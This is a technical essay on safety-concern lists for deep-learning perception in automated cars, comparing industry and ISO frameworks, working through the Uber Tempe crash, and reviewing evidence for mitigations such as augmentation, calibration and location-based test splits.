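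A set of objectives can be incomplete, just as a list of concerns can. In addition to its objectives, EASA expects further measures against the risk that remains when developers can't fully explain a network. For now, it also will not accept learned components with parts at assurance levels A or B, the two most critical levels for aircraft equipment, and it does not let developers lower the level of any part of a learned component. A network whose errors could directly cause a fatal crash would probably be excluded, however many objectives its developers had met.

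## Where the lists agree and differ, and what is specific to deep learning

EASA's objectives can miss a weakness that nobody has thought of, such as a runway detector's reliance on green grass. The driving lists start from the weaknesses, so an engineer who adopts one should know what it leaves out and the others include. The table has a row for each of 17 neutrally worded issues and compares Abrecht and colleagues' fourteen concerns of 2024, the five "lacks" of Sämann and colleagues, the Tampere list by Bakhshi Germi and Rahtu, and the two ISO documents.

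"Named" means a document has an item, heading or property for the issue. "Implied" means the issue comes up only within a broader item or through a measure against it. The marks for ISO/PAS 8800 are based on its public table of contents, the headings of the August 2024 draft, and the accounts by Hawkins and by Pavlitska and colleagues. The marks for ISO/IEC TR 5469 cover the whole document, not just its risk factors.

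| Issue | Bosch 2024 | Five "lacks" | Tampere | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can fully specify the ODD | Named | Implied | Absent | Named | Implied |
| Data miss part of the ODD | Named | Implied | Named | Named | Implied |
| The world changes | Named | Implied | Implied | Named | Implied |
| Sensor or data source differs | Named | Implied | Implied | Named | Implied |
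| Test data leak into development | Named | Implied | Absent | Implied | Implied |
| Labels are wrong | Named | Implied | Named | Implied | Implied |
| Data are biased | Named | Implied | Implied | Implied | Named |
| Ordinary disturbances change the output | Named | Named | Implied | Named | Named |
| Adversarial inputs | Implied | Implied | Implied | Named | Implied |
| Confidence is unreliable | Named | Implied | Implied | Named | Implied |
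| Nobody can follow the reasoning | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Training and architecture choices | Named | Implied | Named | Implied | Implied |
| Metrics ignore danger | Named | Implied | Named | Implied | Implied |
| Rare cases go untested | Named | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| Output comes too late | Implied | Named | Absent | Implied | Implied |
| Hardware fails | Absent | Implied | Named | Named | Named |
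| Intention, specification and result differ | Named | Absent | Absent | Implied | Named |

Only six of the 85 cells are "absent", so the documents agree on most of the subject matter, but they agree much less on which issues deserve their own item. Opacity is the only issue that all five documents name. Four issues are each named in only one document: leakage and rare cases in the Bosch list, late output in the five "lacks", and adversarial inputs in ISO/IEC TR 5469.

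The Bosch column has the most "named" marks because fourteen of the rows come from the fourteen Bosch concerns, so the number of marks is not evidence that the Bosch list is the most complete. Some items from the other documents have no row, such as ISO/IEC's level of automation, which is not a trait of a perception network.

"Implied" also covers a wide range of detail. Sämann and colleagues describe adversarial stickers in some detail under robustness, but mention leakage only in a remark that developers should carefully withhold some data for testing. A few marks depend on which version of a list is used. Bakhshi Germi's later dissertation has a separate item on a hostile environment, which would change the Tampere mark for ordinary disturbances to "named".

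Much of the difference comes from how finely the lists divide the same problem. "Lack of generalisation" covers a new camera, a new type of vehicle and a gap in the training data. Abrecht and colleagues separate these because engineers can control which camera produced their data but not how the world changes. A single method, such as drift detection, can still address several of these concerns.

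### Late output

Sämann and colleagues group a network's running time, number of operations and parameters, and memory use under efficiency. Abrecht and colleagues considered this grouping but rejected it. They treat latency as another property that engineers have to evaluate on the car's own computer.

Both groups consider late output dangerous. In a tenth of a second, a car travels 1.4 metres at 50 km/h and 3.6 metres at 130 km/h. Where a list places latency mainly affects when engineers think about it. If it is under evaluation, they would probably measure it once they have a trained network. If it is under efficiency, they would consider it while choosing the architecture and deciding how many networks the car can run, since a large network may leave too little computing power for a redundant one.

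Considering efficiency early is useful because remedies for other concerns take time to run. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, runs the whole network several times, and ten runs take about ten times as much computation as one. Pavlitska and colleagues note that pruning, which removes weights to make a network smaller and faster, typically reduces its accuracy or robustness. Efficiency therefore deserves its own item, even though a slow network may give the right answer every time.

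### Overconfidence

The Bosch lists treat unreliable confidence as a separate concern. Sämann and colleagues put it under plausibility, with physically impossible outputs such as a pedestrian of an impossible size. Both problems appear in the output, but they need different remedies.

A simple program can catch some impossible outputs. If a camera's focal length is f pixels and an object at distance d is h pixels tall in the image, the object's real height is

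H = h · d / f

In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,500 pixels, a "pedestrian" 300 pixels tall at 20 metres would be 4 metres tall, so the program can reject the detection. It can't detect overconfidence this way, because a wrong answer with 99% confidence may look exactly like a right one.

The remedy for overconfidence is calibration. Sämann and colleagues mention temperature scaling, in which developers divide every class score zᵢ by the same number T before turning the scores into probabilities:

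pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Developers choose the temperature T so that the confidence matches the share of correct answers on data they kept out of training. If the scores of two classes differ by 10, the confidence is 0.99995 when T is 1 and 0.92 when T is 4. Temperature scaling doesn't change which class has the highest score, so it doesn't make the detection of an impossible pedestrian any more plausible.

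Merging the two problems also affected later work. Pavlitska and colleagues adopted the five "lacks" and described implausibility as high confidence in outputs that violate physical laws or common sense. The hazard they give for it is a false obstacle. A network that confidently reports an empty road where someone is standing violates no physical law, so their description does not cover this more dangerous error.

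### Hardware faults

The Bosch lists leave out hardware because they cover the safety of the intended functionality in a system that is otherwise free of faults. Engineers are expected to deal with hardware under ISO 26262. ISO/IEC TR 5469 comes from functional safety, a field that dealt mainly with random hardware failures until software took over many safety functions. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so it has to cover hardware as well.

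The Tampere list, which is not a standard, also includes hardware. Sämann and colleagues touch on hardware under robustness, where they mention sensor data lost on the way to the network because a buffer overflows. A safety engineer would treat this as a system fault, but it reaches the network as a disturbed input.

Both the hardware team and the perception team could overlook an ageing camera. Abrecht and colleagues treat sensor ageing as a distribution shift, while the Tampere list would probably treat a worn camera as defective hardware. If the lens has become slightly cloudy but the camera still meets its specification, the hardware team sees no fault, and the perception team may assume that the hardware team is monitoring the camera. Whichever list a project uses, someone has to be responsible for this case.

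### How the documents connect concerns to mitigations

| Document | Where the mitigations are | What engineers still have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Willers and colleagues, 2020 | Ten approaches in a table with nine concerns | How much mitigation is enough |
| Sämann and colleagues | Under seven stages of development | Which mechanism helps against which "lack" |
| Bakhshi Germi and Rahtu | Beside each concern, with limits and usually a backup plan | When to switch to the backup |
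| Abrecht and colleagues, 2024 | Individual examples in the text | The whole pairing |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Some beside the risk factors, most in clauses on testing, architecture and process | Which measures suit the hazards of their machine |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Examples in a clause and an annex | The causes, and the requirements that link them to measures |

A table organized by concern helps someone checking a safety case, because an empty row shows a gap. A list organized by stage of development is more useful to someone about to train a network who wants to know what to do now. Sämann and colleagues put adversarial training under preprocessing, sensor fusion under the choice of architecture, and the detection of unfamiliar inputs under online monitoring, although all three could help with the same stop sign.

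Abrecht and colleagues separate problems from solutions so that projects can reuse the list. They contrast this with a list by Hendrycks and colleagues for machine learning in general, which includes both robustness, a problem, and monitoring, a solution. A car project that checked off "monitoring" would still not know which weaknesses its monitor should catch.

But the separation also removes the most practical part of the 2020 paper. A generic pairing would still have been a useful starting point, as long as readers didn't mistake it for a finished safety argument.

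The 2020 table also shows where a mitigation helps but not where it does harm. Adversarial training, for example, can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Bakhshi Germi and Rahtu come closest to recording such harms, because the limitations they list include lower accuracy and slow methods. An engineer could improve on all these schemes by listing, for each mitigation, the concerns it is likely to make worse and the tests to repeat after applying it.

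### Testing each issue against simpler systems

Abrecht and colleagues state that two of their four categories, the open-world context and analysis and evaluation, concern any component of an automated driving system. They call the other two, data preparation and network characteristics, specific to deep learning. One way to check this is to ask whether simpler perception systems would have the same problems. Three are useful for comparison:

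- **A hand-written vision algorithm** follows explicit rules. It might report a stop sign wherever it finds a red region with eight straight edges.
- **A classical learned classifier** uses measurements that engineers have designed, such as how many edges in an image run in each direction. It multiplies each measurement by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold.
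- **A radar tracker** predicts where each object will be next and corrects the prediction with new radar echoes. Engineers tune a few parameters, such as how noisy the echoes are, on recordings in which people have marked the real objects.

An issue counts as general if the hand-written algorithm, the tracker and the classical classifier all have it. It counts as specific to deep learning if the first two don't have it and the classifier has it only in part. All other issues count as worse with deep learning. The answers are judgements based on how the systems work, not experimental results.

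| Issue | Hand-written algorithm | Classical classifier | Radar tracker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can fully specify the ODD | Yes | Yes | Yes | General |
| The world changes | Yes | Yes | Yes | General |
| Metrics ignore danger | Yes | Yes | Yes | General |
| Rare cases go untested | Yes | Yes | Yes | General |
| Output comes too late | Yes | Yes | Yes | General |
| Hardware fails | Yes | Yes | Yes | General |
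| Data miss part of the ODD | Partly | Yes | Partly | Worse |
| Sensor or data source differs | Partly | Yes | Partly | Worse |
| Test data leak into development | Partly | Yes | Partly | Worse |
| Labels are wrong | Partly | Yes | Partly | Worse |
| Data are biased | Partly | Yes | Partly | Worse |
| Ordinary disturbances change the output | Partly | Partly | Partly | Worse |
| Adversarial inputs | Partly | Partly | Partly | Worse |
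| Confidence is unreliable | Partly | Yes | Partly | Worse |
| Intention, specification and result differ | Partly | Partly | Partly | Worse |
| Nobody can follow the reasoning | No | Partly | No | Specific |
| Training and architecture choices | No | Partly | No | Specific |

The results largely support Abrecht and colleagues in treating open-world and evaluation problems as general issues, not ones specific to deep learning. Electric scooters, one of their examples, would also cause trouble for a tracker that expects people to move at walking pace. An average score can hide missed pedestrians whether or not the system uses deep learning.

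Late output is also a concern for systems without deep learning, and a network has an advantage because it does roughly the same number of calculations for every image. A simple tracker may compare every echo with every object, which takes 2,000 comparisons for 50 echoes and 40 objects, and 100,000 for 500 echoes and 200 objects. The tracker could therefore be slowest in a crowded street, where speed matters most.

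*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar view of the open world. The position paper is by researchers at TU Braunschweig and engineers from companies including Mercedes-Benz, MAN and Infineon. It argues that research and standards separate "AI" and "non-AI" problems too strictly, and that much of the difficulty comes from driving in a world nobody can fully describe. It also argues that any system operating there needs a careful definition of its possible inputs, whether or not it learns.

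Abrecht and colleagues put data coverage in the open-world category, which applies to any component, but Nolte and colleagues called arguments about whether a data set covers the input space very specific to AI. Both views are partly right. A hand-written algorithm also has gaps, in the situations its programmers failed to imagine. But the programmers can read its rules and work out what it will do in a new situation, whereas a network's answer there depends on what it happened to learn.

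**The data issues.** Calling the data category specific to deep learning goes too far, because any classifier trained on labelled images can suffer from wrong labels, biased data and leakage. Even hand-written algorithms are exposed to one form of leakage. Suppose engineers test 100 versions of an algorithm on the same 10,000 images, and each version has a true error rate of 5%. The measured rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of

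√(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000) ≈ 0.22 percentage points

If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the 100 would appear to have an error rate of about 4.5%. Real versions make many of the same mistakes, so the effect would usually be smaller.

Near-identical frames in the training and test sets are a bigger problem for a deep network than for a tracker with ten parameters, because the network has enough weights to memorise individual images. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* makes a similar distinction. Its statistical methods apply largely regardless of the technology, but learned components need additional care with problems such as overfitting.

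Wrong labels likewise distort the test results of all three systems. A network can also learn the annotators' mistakes, whereas in the tracker the same mistakes would probably shift a noise parameter slightly. However, Abrecht and colleagues note that a small amount of label noise in training may even help a network generalise.

Hand-written algorithms and neural networks are both brittle, but the networks' failures are harder to predict. Shadows, faded paint or glare can defeat a hand-written rule that looks for red octagons, and a good network may well handle these conditions better. Nolte and colleagues attribute networks' brittleness to their non-linear calculations, which also let them approximate almost any relation between inputs and outputs.

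Adversarial inputs are partly a matter of size. A linear classifier computes a score s = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ from its inputs xᵢ and weights wᵢ. An attacker who can change each input by at most ε changes the score most by pushing every input in the direction of its weight's sign:

Δs = ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ|

If the average weight has a size of 0.01 and ε is 0.01, an attacker can shift the score of a linear classifier by 0.1 when it has 1,000 inputs, and by 600 when it has the six million inputs of a two-megapixel colour image. A deep network isn't linear, so the comparison is rough, but it helps explain why many tiny changes can add up. Pavlitska and colleagues likewise suggest that the fragility of linear decision boundaries in high dimensions may be one cause of adversarial vulnerability. Attackers can also fool the simpler systems, for instance with a false lane marking or a radar reflector, but people can understand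 those tricks more easily.

**Confidence.** Like a deep network, a classical linear classifier can keep growing more confident far from its training data. The radar tracker calculates its uncertainty from a few noise parameters, which engineers can compare with measured errors. Its estimate can still be badly wrong if an object moves in a way the motion model doesn't allow for.

Only opacity and the effects of training and architecture choices pass the strict test for being specific to deep learning. A person can read the rule for red octagons and at least see which measurements weigh most in a linear classifier, but nobody can interpret millions of weights in many layers this way.

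Opacity also changes how much the tests have to prove. Nolte and colleagues cite the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who describes careful engineering as a way to form a strong prior belief that a system is safe, which testing then confirms or refutes. Suppose that every safe system passes a test programme and that one unsafe system in ten also passes. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by 10:

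| Belief that the system is safe | Before the tests | After it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers have reviewed readable rules | 90% | 99% |
| Engineers can't review the reasoning | 50% | 91% |

To reach the same 99% from a prior of 50%, the tests would have to be strict enough that only about one unsafe system in 90 passed. These percentages are hypothetical. Nolte and colleagues add that an open world weakens the prior belief that a system is safe, whatever its kind, so replacing the network with readable code would solve only part of the problem.

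Training choices are marked as "partly" specific to deep learning in the table because engineers who build a linear classifier also have to choose its loss and measurements. But with a suitable loss, a linear classifier has a single best set of weights, and any sound training method will find it. The loss of a deep network has many low points, and the one that training reaches can depend on the random starting weights and the order of the images. Two networks trained on the same data can therefore have different weaknesses.

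### What engineers lose by ignoring the general issues

If an engineer skips the six general issues because the car industry dealt with them long before neural networks, the most obvious risk is that the team will try to solve a problem of the whole vehicle by improving the network.

Nolte and colleagues give the hypothetical case of an automated car that passes a row of parked vehicles while a pedestrian, hidden between two of them, is about to step out. The car creates the danger by continuing along the lane at a speed that leaves no time to brake. They trace this behaviour to a missing specification, because nobody had stated that hidden areas can contain people.

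More training images of half-hidden pedestrians would help only once part of the person is visible. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 12.1 metres to stop from 50 km/h (v²/(2a)), so if a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, even a perfect detector with no delay would be too late. From 30 km/h the braking distance is 4.3 metres, and a car that took half a second to react would stop after about 8.5 metres. The solution is to slow down beside parked cars, and the planning software can do this only if someone has specified that the car must respond to hidden areas. This gives the network a new task, from which Nolte and colleagues derive the requirement that the training set contain labelled hidden areas.

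General issues also weaken the non-AI backup that engineers often use to catch the network's errors. The backup works best if it fails in different situations from the network. But if the ODD description leaves out electric scooters, the people who wrote the backup's rules may have overlooked them too. The backup's radar tracker could then lose a scooter in the same scene in which the network mistakes its rider for a pedestrian. A safety argument that treated changes in the world as a problem only for the network would overestimate how much the backup helps.

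The definitions in the standards can encourage this mistake. As Nolte and colleagues explain, ISO/PAS 8800 counts a model as AI if it produces results "without being completely defined by human knowledge". This definition covers the classical classifier but not the hand-written algorithm. A radar tracker with parameters tuned on recordings is arguably borderline. A project could therefore follow the ISO/PAS 8800 requirements on field data and re-evaluation for its network but forget to monitor its hand-written backup in the same way. ISO 21448 requires monitoring the whole function after release, but the team still has to apply that requirement to the backup.

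Nolte and colleagues recommend analysing the driving task and its hazards first, without assuming any particular technology. Engineers can then use the same results for functional safety, SOTIF and AI safety. For example, late braking for a hidden pedestrian would appear once in the analysis, and each team would check whether its own component could cause it. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs development, because there is no settled way to turn a safety target for the whole vehicle into a pass mark for one network.

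## Causes, symptoms and desired properties in the same list

These lists mix different kinds of issues. Annotators make label errors before training begins, late outputs occur while the car is driving, and misleading averages exist only in test reports, so engineers have to intervene at a different point for each. The table places ten items on the ISO 21448 chain, which runs from a weakness in the network, through the condition that triggers it, to a wrong output and dangerous driving. The placements are judgements, and some are open to dispute.

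| Item | Where it appears | Place in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Label errors | Bosch, Tampere | Cause |
| Gaps in the training data | Bosch, Tampere | Cause |
| Change in the world over time | Bosch, ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Source of triggering conditions |
| Adversarial inputs | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Triggering condition |
| Lack of generalisation | Five "lacks" | Functional insufficiency, named after a missing property |
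| Brittleness | Bosch, KI Absicherung | Functional insufficiency, or a name for observed behaviour |
| Flickering detections | Bosch 2024, under brittleness | Symptom (output insufficiency) |
| Late output | Five "lacks", under efficiency | Symptom (output insufficiency) |
| Lack of explainability | All the driving lists | Outside the chain: it hides faults and produces none |
| Average metrics | Bosch, Tampere | Outside the chain: a flaw in the evidence |

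Change over time makes a network's existing weaknesses matter, rather than causing them. Nobody altered any network's weights when electric scooters came onto the streets. A detector that mistakes their riders for pedestrians would have made the same mistake a year earlier if someone had shown it a picture of a scooter rider.

Explainability would not by itself make a detector miss fewer pedestrians. Even with a perfect explanation of the detector, its developers would still have to use that explanation to repair it.

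### The criticism of mixed lists

Abrecht and colleagues object that the five "lacks" describe missing properties of networks, whereas their own list describes the sources of insufficiencies. The description is accurate. "Lack of robustness" names an unmet goal and doesn't indicate whether an engineer should change the data, the loss or the architecture. But Sämann and colleagues never presented the five as causes, which have a separate place in their scheme, and they intended all five for the same stage of it.

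They don't quite keep to this. Their examples of errors include unreliable confidence and a computation that takes too long, but both also appear among the "lacks", under plausibility and efficiency. The same observation then counts as both a weakness and its result, so the weakness doesn't explain the error.

The Bosch list has this problem with brittleness. Abrecht and colleagues count brittleness as a source of weaknesses but define it by how a network behaves, so using it to explain why a detector's output changed is nearly circular. They also call instability from frame to frame a manifestation of brittleness, so a single entry contains both a supposed source and its symptom.

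A reasonable defence is that the general trait, which engineers know of before training, comes before the particular weakness, much like the inherited causes that Sämann and colleagues accept as given.

Read strictly, the 2024 definition fits about half of the fourteen concerns. Seven are sources of weaknesses in the network: limited specifiability, insufficient coverage, poor labels, bias, domain mismatch, the idiosyncrasies of training, and the gap between intention, specification and implementation. Change over time is a source of triggers. Leakage, safety-agnostic evaluation, unknown predictions in rare cases and incomprehensibility mainly affect what engineers know about the network. Brittleness and the difficulties with uncertainty describe its behaviour. The mixture was deliberate under the broader 2020 definition, but the list became inconsistent when the definition narrowed and those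 items stayed.

Abrecht and colleagues also object that Hendrycks and colleagues mix problems with solutions in their four areas of machine-learning safety: robustness, monitoring, alignment (whether a system pursues what people want) and external safety (risks in how people handle such systems). This is a fair objection to using the four areas as the branches of a safety case. But Hendrycks and colleagues were describing open research problems, and how to monitor a network reliably is one of them.

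The Bosch lists contain a similar item. Willers and colleagues list unreliable confidence as a concern and reliable confidence as a mitigation. They concede that confidence information may not help with the perception task itself, but they want it because a safety argument can use it. The concern is therefore largely that a mitigation doesn't work yet. It is also partly a weakness in perception itself, because many object detectors use confidence scores to decide which of several overlapping boxes to keep.

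### Whether overlap is harmless

Abrecht and colleagues acknowledge that their concerns overlap but don't consider this a problem, because a mitigation that works where several concerns overlap addresses all of those concerns. Their example is drift detection, which can help with both kinds of distribution shift.

The reply works for this example because both concerns end with an unfamiliar input, and a monitor can react to it whatever its origin. It works less well when the overlapping items are at different stages of the causal chain. Suppose a detector loses a pedestrian in every third frame. A tracker can fill the gaps, so the planning software receives a steady position. But the network is still as sensitive to small changes in its input, and if one of them makes it miss the pedestrian for two seconds, the tracker has too few detections to work from. A team that marked brittleness as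 solved because the tracks had become smooth would have addressed only the flickering detections.

Overlap can also make a safety case look stronger than it is. For example, a new type of vehicle filmed by a camera that the developers didn't use for training falls under both kinds of shift. If the safety case lists the same drift detector as evidence under each, and the detector misses 10% of such scenes, a reader who assumes the two branches are independent protections would calculate a miss rate of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The real rate is 10%, because there is only one detector. Overlap is harmless only if the safety case shows that the branches share evidence.

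### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at about 72 km/h. The system tracked her until the collision but never classified her as a pedestrian.

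| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
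| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. It treated objects of class "other" as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the system discarded its earlier positions, so each change removed the evidence that the woman was walking across the road.

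The delay left too little time to brake. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs about 42 metres to stop within those limits, so the system had to begin braking roughly 2.1 seconds before the impact. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then held back braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in case of a false alarm. The operator, who had been looking down, began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact.

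NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the crash describes the classification as a fusion of lidar, radar and camera data and doesn't identify it as a deep network. The case can still show which listed concerns an engineer would consult after seeing a perception network behave this way.

The changing labels look like the instability that Abrecht and colleagues describe under brittleness, and the 2020 Bosch table gives five mitigations for that concern. An engineer might also suspect that the training data contained too few people pushing bicycles. Sämann and colleagues didn't pair their mechanisms with their "lacks", so the last two rows show the mechanisms that seem to fit best.

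| List and item | Measures | Likely benefit in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Bosch: brittleness | Confidence output, adversarial defences, testing, analysis of test results, updates | The label changes less often, or the car knows that it is doubtful |
| Bosch: data do not approximate the real world | Data strategy, confidence output, testing, analysis of test results, labelling guidelines | The network recognises a person with a bicycle |
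| Five "lacks": generalisation | Data augmentation, detection of unfamiliar inputs | The car slows down for an object it doesn't recognise |
| Five "lacks": plausibility | Uncertainty estimates, calibration, perhaps a network that uses several frames | The car gives less weight to a doubtful label |

Most of these measures could have helped, but none would have stopped the system from discarding her earlier positions. Steadier labels alone might not have been enough either, because the system would still have treated an object consistently labelled "other" as stationary. Adversarial defences would not have helped, because nobody had attacked the car.

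Willers and colleagues advise penalising repeated misses more than single ones, relying on tracking to compensate for single errors. Even with this penalty, an evaluation could fail to reveal the problem. In Tempe, the system detected an object throughout, so a count of missed objects would have shown nothing wrong, and the label changes disabled the tracking that should have compensated.

If the crash were filed under brittleness, engineers would work on the classifier and leave the path prediction unchanged. Both lists cover perception networks, not the software that uses their output, though Abrecht and colleagues warn that unstable detections are a challenge for trackers. But an engineer who traced how the changing labels affected the car's behaviour would reach the discarded positions in one step.

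Another cause came before the labels. According to the NTSB, Uber's design didn't consider pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. This fits under the gap between intention, specification and implementation in the 2024 Bosch list. Sämann and colleagues would class it as a cause acquired during specification, not as one of the five "lacks".

Uber later made the system keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. Uber also ended the one-second suppression and allowed emergency braking to soften a collision that the car can't avoid. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian from about 88 metres and began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The simulation combined all these changes with others, so we can't tell from it which mattered most.

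Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved the pedestrian without any repair to the classifier, but Uber's system switched that braking off whenever it drove the car. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Treating a symptom is therefore not always worse than fixing its cause, as long as the team knows that the cause is still there.

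### A rule for sorting items

To sort an item, an engineer can first imagine removing it and nothing else. If the car would drive exactly as before, the item concerns the evidence or the engineers' understanding. Incomprehensibility and a misleading average in a finished test report both belong here. If the car might drive differently, the next question is where someone would find the item:

- in the records of development, such as the labels, the data or the specification: a cause;
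- in the finished network, even with the car parked in a garage: a functional insufficiency;
- in the road scene: a triggering condition;
- only in the log of a drive: an output insufficiency or hazardous behaviour.

The team can then also record where each mitigation acts. If every mitigation listed against a cause acts on the output, as a tracker does, the cause remains, and the team should state this in the safety case.

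Some items need two entries. A wrong label is a cause if it is in the training set and a flaw in the evidence if it is in the test set. An average metric that only appears in a final report does not affect how the car behaves, but developers who use it to choose between candidate networks may put a worse one into the car.

In practice, it is also hard to distinguish a weakness from its symptom. Sämann and colleagues point out that insufficiencies become apparent only when particular data produce measurable errors. Until engineers find a group of inputs that reliably produces the error, "brittle" may only summarize the wrong outputs they have seen.

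The rule's greatest limit is that what counts as a cause depends on where the analysis stops. A perception engineer analyzing the Tempe crash might stop at a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. In NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the probable cause is the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted, and Uber's poor management of safety risks contributed. Both accounts can be correct. Two teams using the rule will agree on their sorting only if they first agree on whose decisions they are examining and how far back.

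## Evidence that the listed mitigations work

Even when engineers have traced a weakness to its cause, they still need to know whether the measure listed against that cause helps. The 2020 Bosch table pairs concerns with mitigations but includes no measurements. For five of these pairings, researchers have published experiments or at least documented cases. The evidence gets one of three grades:

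- **Driving data:** researchers measured the effect on a perception task with data that cars recorded on real roads.
- **Benchmark:** researchers measured it only on general image collections, artificially altered images or simulated scenes.
- **Argued only:** the mitigation is plausible, but the studies covered here did not measure its effect.

| Concern | Mitigation | Grade | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
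| Brittleness | Training on altered images | Benchmark | Better results under disturbances that were absent from training |
| Unreliable confidence | Repeated runs of a randomised network | Benchmark | Useful for unfamiliar objects, poor for distorted images |
| Leakage | Training and test data from different places | Driving data | One network's score fell by 10 points on one data set and 46 on another |
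| Metrics that ignore danger | Scores and losses weighted by danger | Driving data | The best-scoring network can change, and a few more nearby pedestrians are detected |
| Poor labels | Checking and correcting labels | Argued only | Researchers found errors but did not measure the benefit of correcting them |

None of these experiments used a network's output to control a car, so even the top grade does not measure risk on the road.

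### Brittleness: training on altered images

AugMix, the training method that KI Absicherung used against brittleness, alters each image with short chains of simple operations such as rotation or a change of contrast. It blends the results with random weights and mixes the blend with the original. The network sees the original and two such mixtures, and an extra term in the loss penalises it for answering them differently. If p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the network's class probabilities for the three images and M is their average, the term is

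JSD = ⅓ · Σₖ Σᵢ pₖ,ᵢ · log(pₖ,ᵢ / Mᵢ)

where i runs over the classes. If the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 for all three images, the term is zero. If the probability drops to 0.3 for one of the mixtures, the term rises to about 0.19, and training pushes the answers back together.

Hüger summarised the outcome of the tests on 14 unfamiliar corruptions as improved robustness and generalisation, but an engineer would also need to know the size of the gain and its cost on clean images. If the method raises accuracy on disturbed images by g points and lowers it on clean ones by c points, the average improves only if the share of disturbed images exceeds

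c / (c + g)

If a mitigation adds 10 points of accuracy in bad weather and loses 1 point otherwise, it raises average accuracy only when the car meets bad weather more than about 9% of the time. A car that meets bad weather 5% of the time would have a lower average accuracy, although the trade might still be worthwhile if its bad-weather errors are the dangerous ones.

Artificial corruption also reproduces only some of the effects of bad weather. A program can add streaks of rain to a street image, but it doesn't add the umbrellas and hoods that pedestrians use in the rain. KI Absicherung members therefore recommended also testing on recordings made in bad weather.

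For adversarial inputs, the project's example was the Wiener filter, which relies on the traces that attacks leave in an image's frequencies. The researchers averaged the frequency patterns of 2,975 images and found similar artefacts across image types and attacks. This finding covers only the attacks they tried, and an attacker who knows about the filter could look for a disturbance without the usual trace. These attacks also make changes that people can't see, whereas a sticker on a stop sign is visible and covers one small area, so the result is weak evidence about the attack that most concerns car developers.

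### Confidence under shift

Monte Carlo dropout and similar methods give a useful warning only if the disagreement between runs grows when the input differs from the training data. KI Absicherung members wrote that engineers have to test this assumption rigorously before relying on it in a safety case.

Bakhshi Germi tested a closely related method on the general image datasets CIFAR and COCO, not on driving scenes. The warnings worked much better for unfamiliar classes than for partly hidden or darkened objects, which are common in driving.

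A low overall calibration error can similarly hide poor calibration in some conditions. Suppose developers calibrate a detector on daylight images, and 90% of its detections with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. At night its confidence is still 0.9, but only 70% of those detections are correct. If 5% of the test images show night scenes, the overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.89, so the overall calibration error is only 0.01, although the error at night is 0.2. Developers would have to calculate the error separately for each condition in the ODD.

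Even a fairly good warning can be hard to use. Suppose the network is wrong in 1% of scenes, and a monitor flags 80% of those scenes and 5% of the others. Only about one warning in seven is then justified (0.008 out of 0.0575), so a car that braked at every warning would usually brake unnecessarily.

### Leakage: testing in places the network has not seen

The best measurements concern online mapping, in which a network draws lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings from camera or lidar data without a stored map. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), researchers from Chalmers University of Technology and the driving-software company Zenseact examined two public data sets, nuScenes (recorded in Boston and Singapore) and Argoverse 2 (recorded in six US cities). Neither splits a recorded sequence between training and test data, but cars drove the same streets repeatedly, so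 the same junction can appear in both.

The researchers redivided the data by location. In their first division, all sets cover the same cities but different areas within them, with similar shares of weather, time of day and type of neighbourhood where the data allowed. In a harder version, the test data come from cities or districts missing from the training data. They then retrained and retested published networks. The table shows MapTRv2's mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, which counts a drawn line as correct if it lies within 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres of the true one.

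| | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test samples within 5 m of a training sample, original division | 85.5% | 41.9% |
| The same after division by area | 1.1% | 0% |
| Score, original division | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| Score, divided by area | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| Average score, other cities or districts | 21.4 | 45.5 |

Networks that draw maps as lines dropped by an average of more than 35 points on nuScenes and more than 12 on Argoverse 2. There were also direct signs of memorisation. A network trained on the original division correctly drew a road edge that was completely hidden in the images, and a lane divider behind trucks and barriers. It processed one moment at a time, so it could not have used earlier views of them. After training on the new division, it drew neither.

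Another experiment used four times as many training samples from the same nuScenes drives. This raised MapTRv2's score by up to 24.9 points on the original division, but by at most 0.7 on the new one. The extra frames of the same streets barely helped on new streets, which a team relying on the original test would have missed.

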